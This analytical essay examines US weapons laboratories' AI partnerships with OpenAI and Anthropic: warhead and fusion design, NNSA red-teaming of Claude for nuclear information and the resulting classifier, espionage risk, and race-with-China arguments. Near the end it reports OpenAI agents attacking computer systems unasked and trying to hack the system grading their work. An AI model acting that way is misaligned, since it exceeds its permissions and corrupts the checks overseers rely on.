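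The fact sheet covers AI in general rather than what OpenAI agreed to, and Los Alamos could pursue much of the plan with its own models. But OpenAI's model is on a machine that weapons designers share, so it's fair to ask whether the company's review would allow its use in designing a new warhead.

The two descriptions may be compatible. Most people at Los Alamos would probably say reliable modern warheads reduce the risk of war by deterring an attack. Someone who thinks new weapons encourage an arms race would disagree and find OpenAI's wording misleading. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether it could veto a use, or what it would do if a laboratory wanted help with something OpenAI's staff found objectionable.

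A more dangerous use would be helping officers interpret a warning of attack or decide whether to launch. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos listed this among Venado's uses. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative says in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that governments are bringing AI into nuclear systems before they have the safety frameworks to manage it. It calls for new reviews in every country with nuclear weapons.

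### Checking the answers

Validation means checking a model's or simulation's output against experiment before relying on it, as the weapons laboratories already do with their codes. Physicists can also read the equations in a conventional code. They trust the code for cases like those they have tested, and trust it less for a design that differs a lot from those cases.

Large AI models are harder to check because nobody can read their reasoning off the weights. During the directors' conversation at OpenAI's forum in June 2026, one director said that "we don't actually believe what our modeling and simulation tells us", at least until the scientists have convinced themselves that it's real. The director argued that someone who understands the physics inside a simulation has some idea of how it reached its answer (OpenAI, *Building the Future of AI*, 2026). Experimental checks matter more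 without that understanding.

How much a laboratory needs to check a model's output depends on what it uses the model for. A physicist can test simulation code drafted by o3 like any other code, but to test a new warhead material that o3 recommends, someone has to make the material and subject it to extreme conditions.

Those experiments are slow. Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) fires lasers at a tiny capsule of fusion fuel to create some of the conditions of a nuclear detonation. Budil told Scripps News that NIF fired one shot with a chance of ignition every three to four weeks. Ignition means that the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver. Mason testified that the main particle accelerator at Los Alamos, which the laboratory needs to certify weapons, was over 50 years old and spent six months of each year on maintenance and start-up. In the other six months, it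 delivered less than half of its scheduled beam time.

An AI system can propose many good designs and help choose the few worth testing, which is valuable when experiments are scarce, but it doesn't repair the accelerator. Judging by the directors' own account of validation, repairing old facilities may do as much to meet the deadlines as a better model would. Mason also asked Congress to fund such repairs, and argued that AI makes experiments more valuable because their results provide the data for training specialised models.

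### What AI has done in weapons and fusion design

The most detailed public results come from fusion research, which uses some of the same physics as weapons. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, a Livermore-led paper from 2025, describes a system called MADA, built on frontier reasoning models. Its agents set up simulations of a fuel capsule, run them and use the results to train a fast approximate model. They examine the plots, change the design and try again. The paper reports that the agents reached ignition in simulation.

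NIF first achieved ignition in 2022, in an experiment that humans designed. Agents can now carry out the design loop by themselves, but a real capsule might still perform worse than expected.

An earlier demonstration of MADA suggests that this work does not require a frontier company. The team used an open-source language model and trained it further on internal documentation for one of the laboratory's codes. *AI speeds up fusion target design*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that the system turned a hand-drawn capsule and a request in plain English into a full set of simulation instructions, then ran thousands of simulations and produced a new design. The later version may well be much better, but a fair test would run an open-source model and a frontier model on the same problem.

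Los Alamos reports something similar for URSA, its own system of research agents. In fusion design, where a search can take thousands of demanding simulations, URSA chose candidates well enough to reduce the number of runs "significantly", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026), which gives no figure. The laboratory thinks URSA could also help modernise the stockpile, but admits that the agents sometimes misread data or miscommunicate with other software. It says it has to improve the safeguards against these errors before using the agents where mistakes would have serious consequences.

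The closest thing to a finished weapons-related product is Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that the NNSA (2026) announced in June. The agency said that AI, supercomputing and 3D printing had taken the vehicle from design to flight testing much faster than usual and at lower cost. Brandon Williams, who leads the NNSA, promoted it in September as a break with the past in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says in *AI at LLNL* that it used AI to optimise the payload. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the project's speed, because the project combined several new methods and 3D printing alone can save a lot of time on a prototype.

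The laboratories have said much less about what o3 has achieved on Venado. That's to be expected with secret work and isn't evidence that the model has failed, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what the directors say.

### Who can tell whether a model is dangerous?

Defenders also argue that the partnerships help protect the public. An AI company wants to know whether its model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, but its staff can't easily find out because the information they'd need to judge the model's answers is classified. NNSA experts can recognize when an alarming answer is wrong or a dull one contains a crucial detail.

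This argument is weaker for biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers, but the laboratories can still offer biologists and places to run experiments. In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study with OpenAI of how much GPT-4o helped people with practical laboratory work. Participants would carry out and troubleshoot safe, standard tasks as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and researchers would measure whether the model improved their completion rate and accuracy. Earlier tests had found that GPT-4 gave a "mild uplift", but they covered only written tasks. The new design was an improvement because making an experiment work is harder than describing one.

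Los Alamos published the plan before it had results. When OpenAI announced the Venado deal six months later, it called the collaboration "successful" but reported no findings.

The NNSA's tests of AI models for nuclear risks started with Anthropic in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous information, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that people without access to classified information could use it.

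Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmful and harmless. Because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, they tested it on artificial prompts instead of real examples. Anthropic generated hundreds of these prompts, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to the NNSA to check. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

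These figures are good, but they come from a small and unusual sample. If the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and made no other mistakes, an overall error rate of 3.8% means about 73% of the prompts were harmful. The test used a little over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, so only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80.

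Harmful requests are rare among real users. If 100,000 people ask innocent nuclear questions and ten ask dangerous ones, a 2% false alarm rate would produce 2,000 false alarms alongside nine or ten real ones.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's traffic. When the Middle East was in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were deliberately sending alarming prompts and didn't know it was running. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to tell a nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

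Anthropic promised to share its method with other AI companies through an industry body. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* that Google DeepMind has also been looking for its own nuclear experts to help prevent misuse. Hiring physicists helps, but a former weapons scientist can't lawfully share classified information with colleagues who lack clearance, so the companies would still need the government for the hardest judgements.

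I find no comparable need for the laboratories to be customers of the companies they test.

The NNSA could examine a model for nuclear risks without using it to design anything, and it would ideally examine every frontier model, including those from companies it doesn't buy from. Budil prefers a closer relationship. She told Scripps News that laboratory experts who work with new models can see how an adversary might misuse them, and that companies can then add guardrails "only" where they're needed, instead of the government regulating up front. This is a reason to give the laboratories early access, but the approach depends on companies choosing to act on what the experts find.

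### Could the partnerships make espionage easier?

Jacob Wentz supports the partnerships but raises the main security objection to them in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS. He thinks they create two problems.

More organisations will handle valuable data, so a spy could steal a laboratory's data by breaking into the least secure of them instead of the laboratory itself. Nuclear weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the related research is done on ordinary ones, and DOE plans to share scientific data with companies and universities through the cloud. Wentz notes that a hacking group linked to China has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to reach sensitive data elsewhere.

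Wentz also worries that the government could mistake commercial theft for spying on nuclear weapons. Suppose Chinese hackers break into a system where an AI company works with Livermore, intending to steal the company's model weights. American officials might see an intruder near nuclear research, conclude that China is spying on the arsenal, and retaliate much more strongly than they would for commercial spying. Wentz thinks this danger might also deter some attackers, but deterrence only works if the hackers know what kind of system they have entered.

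When Scripps News asked Budil about national security risks, she said that the laboratories defend their networks aggressively and that AI gave her few additional worries. She also saw a security benefit for the companies, because their models would run behind the laboratories' firewalls. She said OpenAI needn't fear that its proprietary information would leak from Venado.

This is a good answer for Venado, where the model runs on a classified network. It doesn't cover data that a laboratory sends to a partner, or the copies of the model that OpenAI keeps on its own systems. For those, Wentz recommends that Congress renew the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and that the government treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure. He also wants DOE to verify everyone who gets access to the shared scientific cloud and to keep the most sensitive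 data inside the laboratories. Withholding that data would limit what the companies gain from the partnerships, since data they can't find anywhere else is a large part of what Mason offered them.

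## How does competition with China enter the argument?

Under both Biden and Trump, officials have mentioned China more often as a reason to move quickly on the partnerships than as a reason to be careful about them because of Chinese espionage.

When DOE pitched FASST in 2024, it warned that the government had fallen behind industry in AI while adversaries were investing in it. Utility Dive reported that Senator Manchin wanted the country to act "before our adversaries do". The same worry shaped policy beyond DOE. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the mental work people do) would gain irreversible dominance.

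Chris Wright put the argument more dramatically in February 2025, when he called AI "the next Manhattan Project" outside Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos. He said coming second would be "equally harrowing", according to Laskey in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*. He repeated the comparison at Oak Ridge on the day of the AI Jam. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) quotes him describing that day's work with technology companies as "an important step in our efforts to secure America's future".

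Trump's Genesis order, as printed in the Federal Register, also invokes the Manhattan Project and describes a race for "global technology dominance". It doesn't mention China, and it asks officials to look for opportunities for international scientific collaboration. But two weeks later, Darío Gil named China when he testified before a House committee with the directors of all 17 laboratories. In *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, Gil (2025) called China "our only peer competitor and adversary" and science and technology "the new currency of strategic power". He said that winning the race required partnerships because the private sector carries out nearly 70% of American research and development, and he gave the NNSA's work with OpenAI as an example. But that 70% includes drug companies and carmakers, so it is weak evidence of how much DOE needs an AI company.

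The Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent. Teknovation.biz reports that Wright asked his audience at Oak Ridge to imagine a world in which the Nazis had built the bomb first. Germany never came close, but the Allies confirmed this only in late 1944, so for much of the war the Americans were competing with an opponent that had mostly stopped trying to build one. Wright could fairly reply that they had no way of knowing, and that China is plainly still competing. But in the 1940s the government hired companies to build what it wanted and owned the result, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic own their models. If the comparison supports anything, it supports a public programme like FASST at least as well as it supports the present partnerships.

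### What kind of rival?

"Competition with China" covers several different worries, and they don't all support the same policy.

One argument is that China is building up its nuclear arsenal, so the United States may soon have to deter two large nuclear powers instead of one. This is a reason to finish the warhead programmes that Budil described to Congress, and to use AI if it speeds them up, regardless of how good Chinese AI is.

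Another worry is Chinese competition in science generally. Budil told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that China was making "massive investments" in fusion, including a laser that would probably be significantly more energetic than Livermore's. She thought the United States still led in laser fusion because a good experiment takes more than a powerful laser, and she hoped to protect the West's position by cooperating with Europe, Japan and South Korea. She also said that "it does help that China is racing ahead", since the government now understands that keeping pace will take a big push. Laboratory directors therefore have a reason to talk about the competition, though that doesn't make it any less real.

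Wright and Gil worry most about AI itself. They think a country with better AI would gain in defence, industry and science at once. DOE's contribution is least obvious here, because the companies would build their models whether or not Los Alamos used them. The laboratories can offer data and testing, and perhaps a scientific understanding of the models. Jason Pruet told Dickman that nobody can predict what a model will do with ten times more computing. He cited a colleague, Juston Moore, who thinks the first nation to understand AI models scientifically would have a great strategic advantage. Physicists with big computers seem well suited to that problem, though they could also work on it with open-weight models.

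### The AI overhang

Budil and Mason discussed these worries at OpenAI's forum in June 2026, and OpenAI published the transcript. The moderators were Don Haynes and Brian Spears, who lead AI work at Los Alamos and Livermore. The setting was friendly because a supplier was hosting and colleagues were asking the questions. Nobody pressed the directors on whether they needed OpenAI in particular.

Budil said the world had become much more dangerous and unstable than people expected ten years ago. She thought advantage now came less from military might than from anticipating threats and adapting quickly. Her example was Ukraine, which had held off Russia with cheap drones that it kept improving, while the United States still prefers big, complicated systems.

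Budil worried that her own laboratory, Livermore, was changing fast but was "still too slow". Much of its equipment lacks the sensors and automation that AI would need. Because of secrecy rules, Livermore removes the parts that communicate from the smart machines it buys, so staff sometimes can't get the data out. The laboratory has also trained its staff to be deliberate and conservative. Budil said there were good reasons for that caution, but that it no longer suited the environment.

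The speakers called this problem the "AI overhang", the gap between what AI can already do and what institutions have managed to use. The gap can grow even as Livermore gets better at using AI, if models improve faster than the laboratory can install them, train its staff and connect its instruments.

The directors disagreed somewhat about where the gap matters most. Budil said her researchers were "all in", while the people responsible for weapons were more cautious. She found the biggest gap in ordinary support work, where staff were enthusiastic but had "zero knowledge of what's possible". Mason was relaxed about support work, because running a laboratory is like running any large organisation and companies were already trying to sell him tools for it. He was mainly concerned about weapons work, because "there is no commercial market for nuclear weapons".

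If Budil is right, the laboratories can close the largest gap with ordinary software and training. Mason's answer is a better reason for special partnerships, but even in weapons work an agreement with OpenAI won't add sensors to old equipment or change the secrecy rules.

Budil nevertheless wanted the laboratories and the companies to work as peers, with people moving between them. She complained that the laboratories spent their time worrying about conflicts of interest and about which companies got what, and called that model "just dumb in this environment". Some of the rules behind those worries are probably too slow. But they also stop a laboratory from favouring a company whose products its staff like or hope to work on one day, and competition with China doesn't reduce that temptation.

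One of the directors (it's unclear from the transcript which) gave a historical reason for new arrangements. After the Second World War, the government had nuclear energy, radar and computing, and needed to help industry use them. It took years to build the institutions for that, such as the National Science Foundation and export controls. With AI the problem is reversed, because private companies have the technology and the government has to work out how to benefit from it, probably in less time. This is a persuasive case for some new arrangement, though not necessarily a partnership.

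### Do small advantages compound?

Mason described science as "a feedback machine", in which breakthroughs improve a country's capabilities, and better capabilities make the next breakthrough easier. Growth of this kind is exponential, so a country that advances slightly faster eventually gains a large lead.

Mason thinks nuclear weapons bought time during the Cold War by deterring the Soviet Union, day after day, from sending its tanks into West Germany. The United States and its allies used that time to pull further ahead technologically every year, until their economic model overwhelmed the Soviet one. He thinks AI could help with both the weapons that buy time and the science done in that time. He expects the benefit from the science to show up in 20 years, not five.

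Suppose, for example, that two countries start with equal scientific capabilities, and one's grow by 7% a year while the other's grow by 5%. After *t* years, the ratio between them is (1.07/1.05)^*t*, so the faster country is about 10% ahead after five years and about 46% after 20.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on several assumptions.

- **The advantage has to last.** If the faster country slows to 5% after five years, it stays about 10% ahead and never gets to 46%.
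- **The rival can't simply copy.** Suppose the slower country can copy every advance two years late. Then it is always two years behind, and at 7% growth the leader is about 14% ahead however long the race continues.
- **The partnerships have to cause it.** If they account for only half a percentage point of growth, so that the comparison is between 5.5% and 5%, they produce a lead of about 10% after 20 years.

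Copying looks like the biggest problem. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that Chinese developers were following closely behind American ones because they were getting around export controls on chips and using distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. It thought the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acted against both. Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a policy, so its estimate deserves some suspicion. But if the company is even roughly right, the lead depends heavily on what Washington does about chips and copying, which a partnership with Livermore doesn't address.

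AI can also help the country that is behind. Pruet told Dickman about a friend at Los Alamos who reviews papers from rural Chinese universities. For years the papers were hard to read, then suddenly they became "beautifully written and argued". American scientists had benefited for decades from the dominance of English, and Pruet thought AI had eroded that advantage overnight.

Mason's reply is that a rival may be able to copy a model, but can't so easily copy 80 years of experimental data or thousands of physicists who know how to use the model well. A lead in using AI may therefore last longer than a lead in building it, which is a good reason to close the overhang. But China also has laboratories and physicists, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing different kinds of progress from American ones.

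The Soviet comparison also makes the contest look easier than it is. The Soviet Union had a weak civilian economy and limited access to Western technology, while China manufactures much of what the rest of the world buys. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks why people treat AI models as decisive and let manufacturing, energy and engineering talent "fade into the background". It also asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. Neither Wright in his speeches nor Gil in his testimony gives an answer that can be checked.

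### Does talk of a race make the race worse?

Pruet, a leading advocate for AI at Los Alamos, told Dickman in March 2025 that AI was increasingly likely to give some nations "potentially decisive advantages". Yet he was "increasingly uncomfortable" with seeing this as a traditional arms race. He said that many thoughtful people believed AI posed enormous risks to humanity, and that China's leaders had reportedly come to the same view. He suggested that the only way to manage those risks might involve new kinds of international agreements.

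Pruet also gave an example of how a race can speed up. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie. Within six months, he said, China's government had launched a national AI strategy. One of the directors argued at OpenAI's forum that impressive achievements, such as fusion ignition or the James Webb Space Telescope, deter adversaries by showing what the United States can do. They may, but China responded to AlphaGo's demonstration of what AI could do by investing in AI.

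International relations scholars call the underlying problem a security dilemma, in which each country does something it considers defensive, the other sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Dario Amodei of ignoring this problem when he emphasises hostility to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that Washington's winner-takes-all view of AI increases the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

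Neither essay is aimed at DOE, but Mason's account of strategic surprise closely fits the pattern. According to OpenAI's transcript, he expected it to get harder to see what other countries were working on, because AI lets researchers skip many of the steps that intelligence analysts watch for. He concluded that the only way to avoid surprise was "pushing as hard as we can". A Chinese laboratory director could reason the same way, and each side's efforts would then confirm the other's fears. Budil's answer to the same question was less open to this objection. She included resilience among the responses to surprise and mentioned Livermore's work on quickly developing treatments for engineered diseases. Such treatments make an attack less useful without threatening anyone.

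It's easy to exaggerate how much the language matters, since Beijing presumably cares more about chip controls than about what two physicists say on a stage. Even Bauschard, who is very critical of the race narrative, thinks the United States can't simply stop while China continues. Still, Wright compared AI to the atomic bomb while the laboratories that design American warheads were preparing to install OpenAI's model. A Chinese official could reasonably take both as evidence about American intentions.

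The more extreme arguments for racing also rely on stronger assumptions. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that the usual case for racing assumes AI could give one superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Mason's compounding argument doesn't need that assumption. But he compared it to the idea that the first company with self-improving AI will advance so quickly that rivals never catch up, and the AI companies became much more nervous about that idea a few months later.

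### Can the laboratories hurry while the companies slow down?

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a group of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering a slowdown.

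This position and the one the directors took in June are mostly about different things, though they sound like opposites. Budil and Mason wanted their staff to make better use of AI, including models that already existed. Amodei wanted companies to take longer before building much stronger models, and he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Livermore could spend two years connecting its instruments to today's models without anybody training a new one. A slowdown would even help with the overhang, because institutions catch up faster when models improve more slowly.

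The positions conflict in other places. Budil said that her researchers wanted the "latest, greatest tools", not last year's. The Genesis order calls for a "dramatic acceleration" in the development of AI as well as its use, and Gil told Congress that DOE was investing in "self-improving AI models" for science. A model that gets better at designing batteries differs from an AI system that designs its own successor. But if the laboratories' data and experts help companies train stronger general-purpose models, the partnerships speed up the development that Amodei wants to slow.

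If a small difference in growth matters enormously after 20 years, as the compounding argument holds, a one-sided slowdown looks very damaging to the side that slows. Leavy (2026) takes this view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a roughly ten-to-one American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. But that estimate is for safety rules, and a limit on the speed of development could have a larger effect.

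Amodei hopes to avoid the choice by slowing down while keeping chips from China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected a pause, proposed legal "speed limits" on self-improvement, and wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". It is hard to persuade Beijing to accept this combination, since it dismissed the first essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But some cooperation is evidently possible, since the White House and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

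Amodei has interests of his own. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing everyone down, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The laboratories could provide some of the independent judgement that Karpf finds missing, but that would be harder for directors who regard the companies as peers and want to match their speed.

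Adopting existing models faster can itself be dangerous if those models misbehave. The agents in the OpenAI incident were pursuing a task and also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Budil wants to push her more cautious weapons staff to adopt AI sooner than they would choose to, but they are the people she would most want to consult about what happens when an agent on a classified network finds a shortcut.
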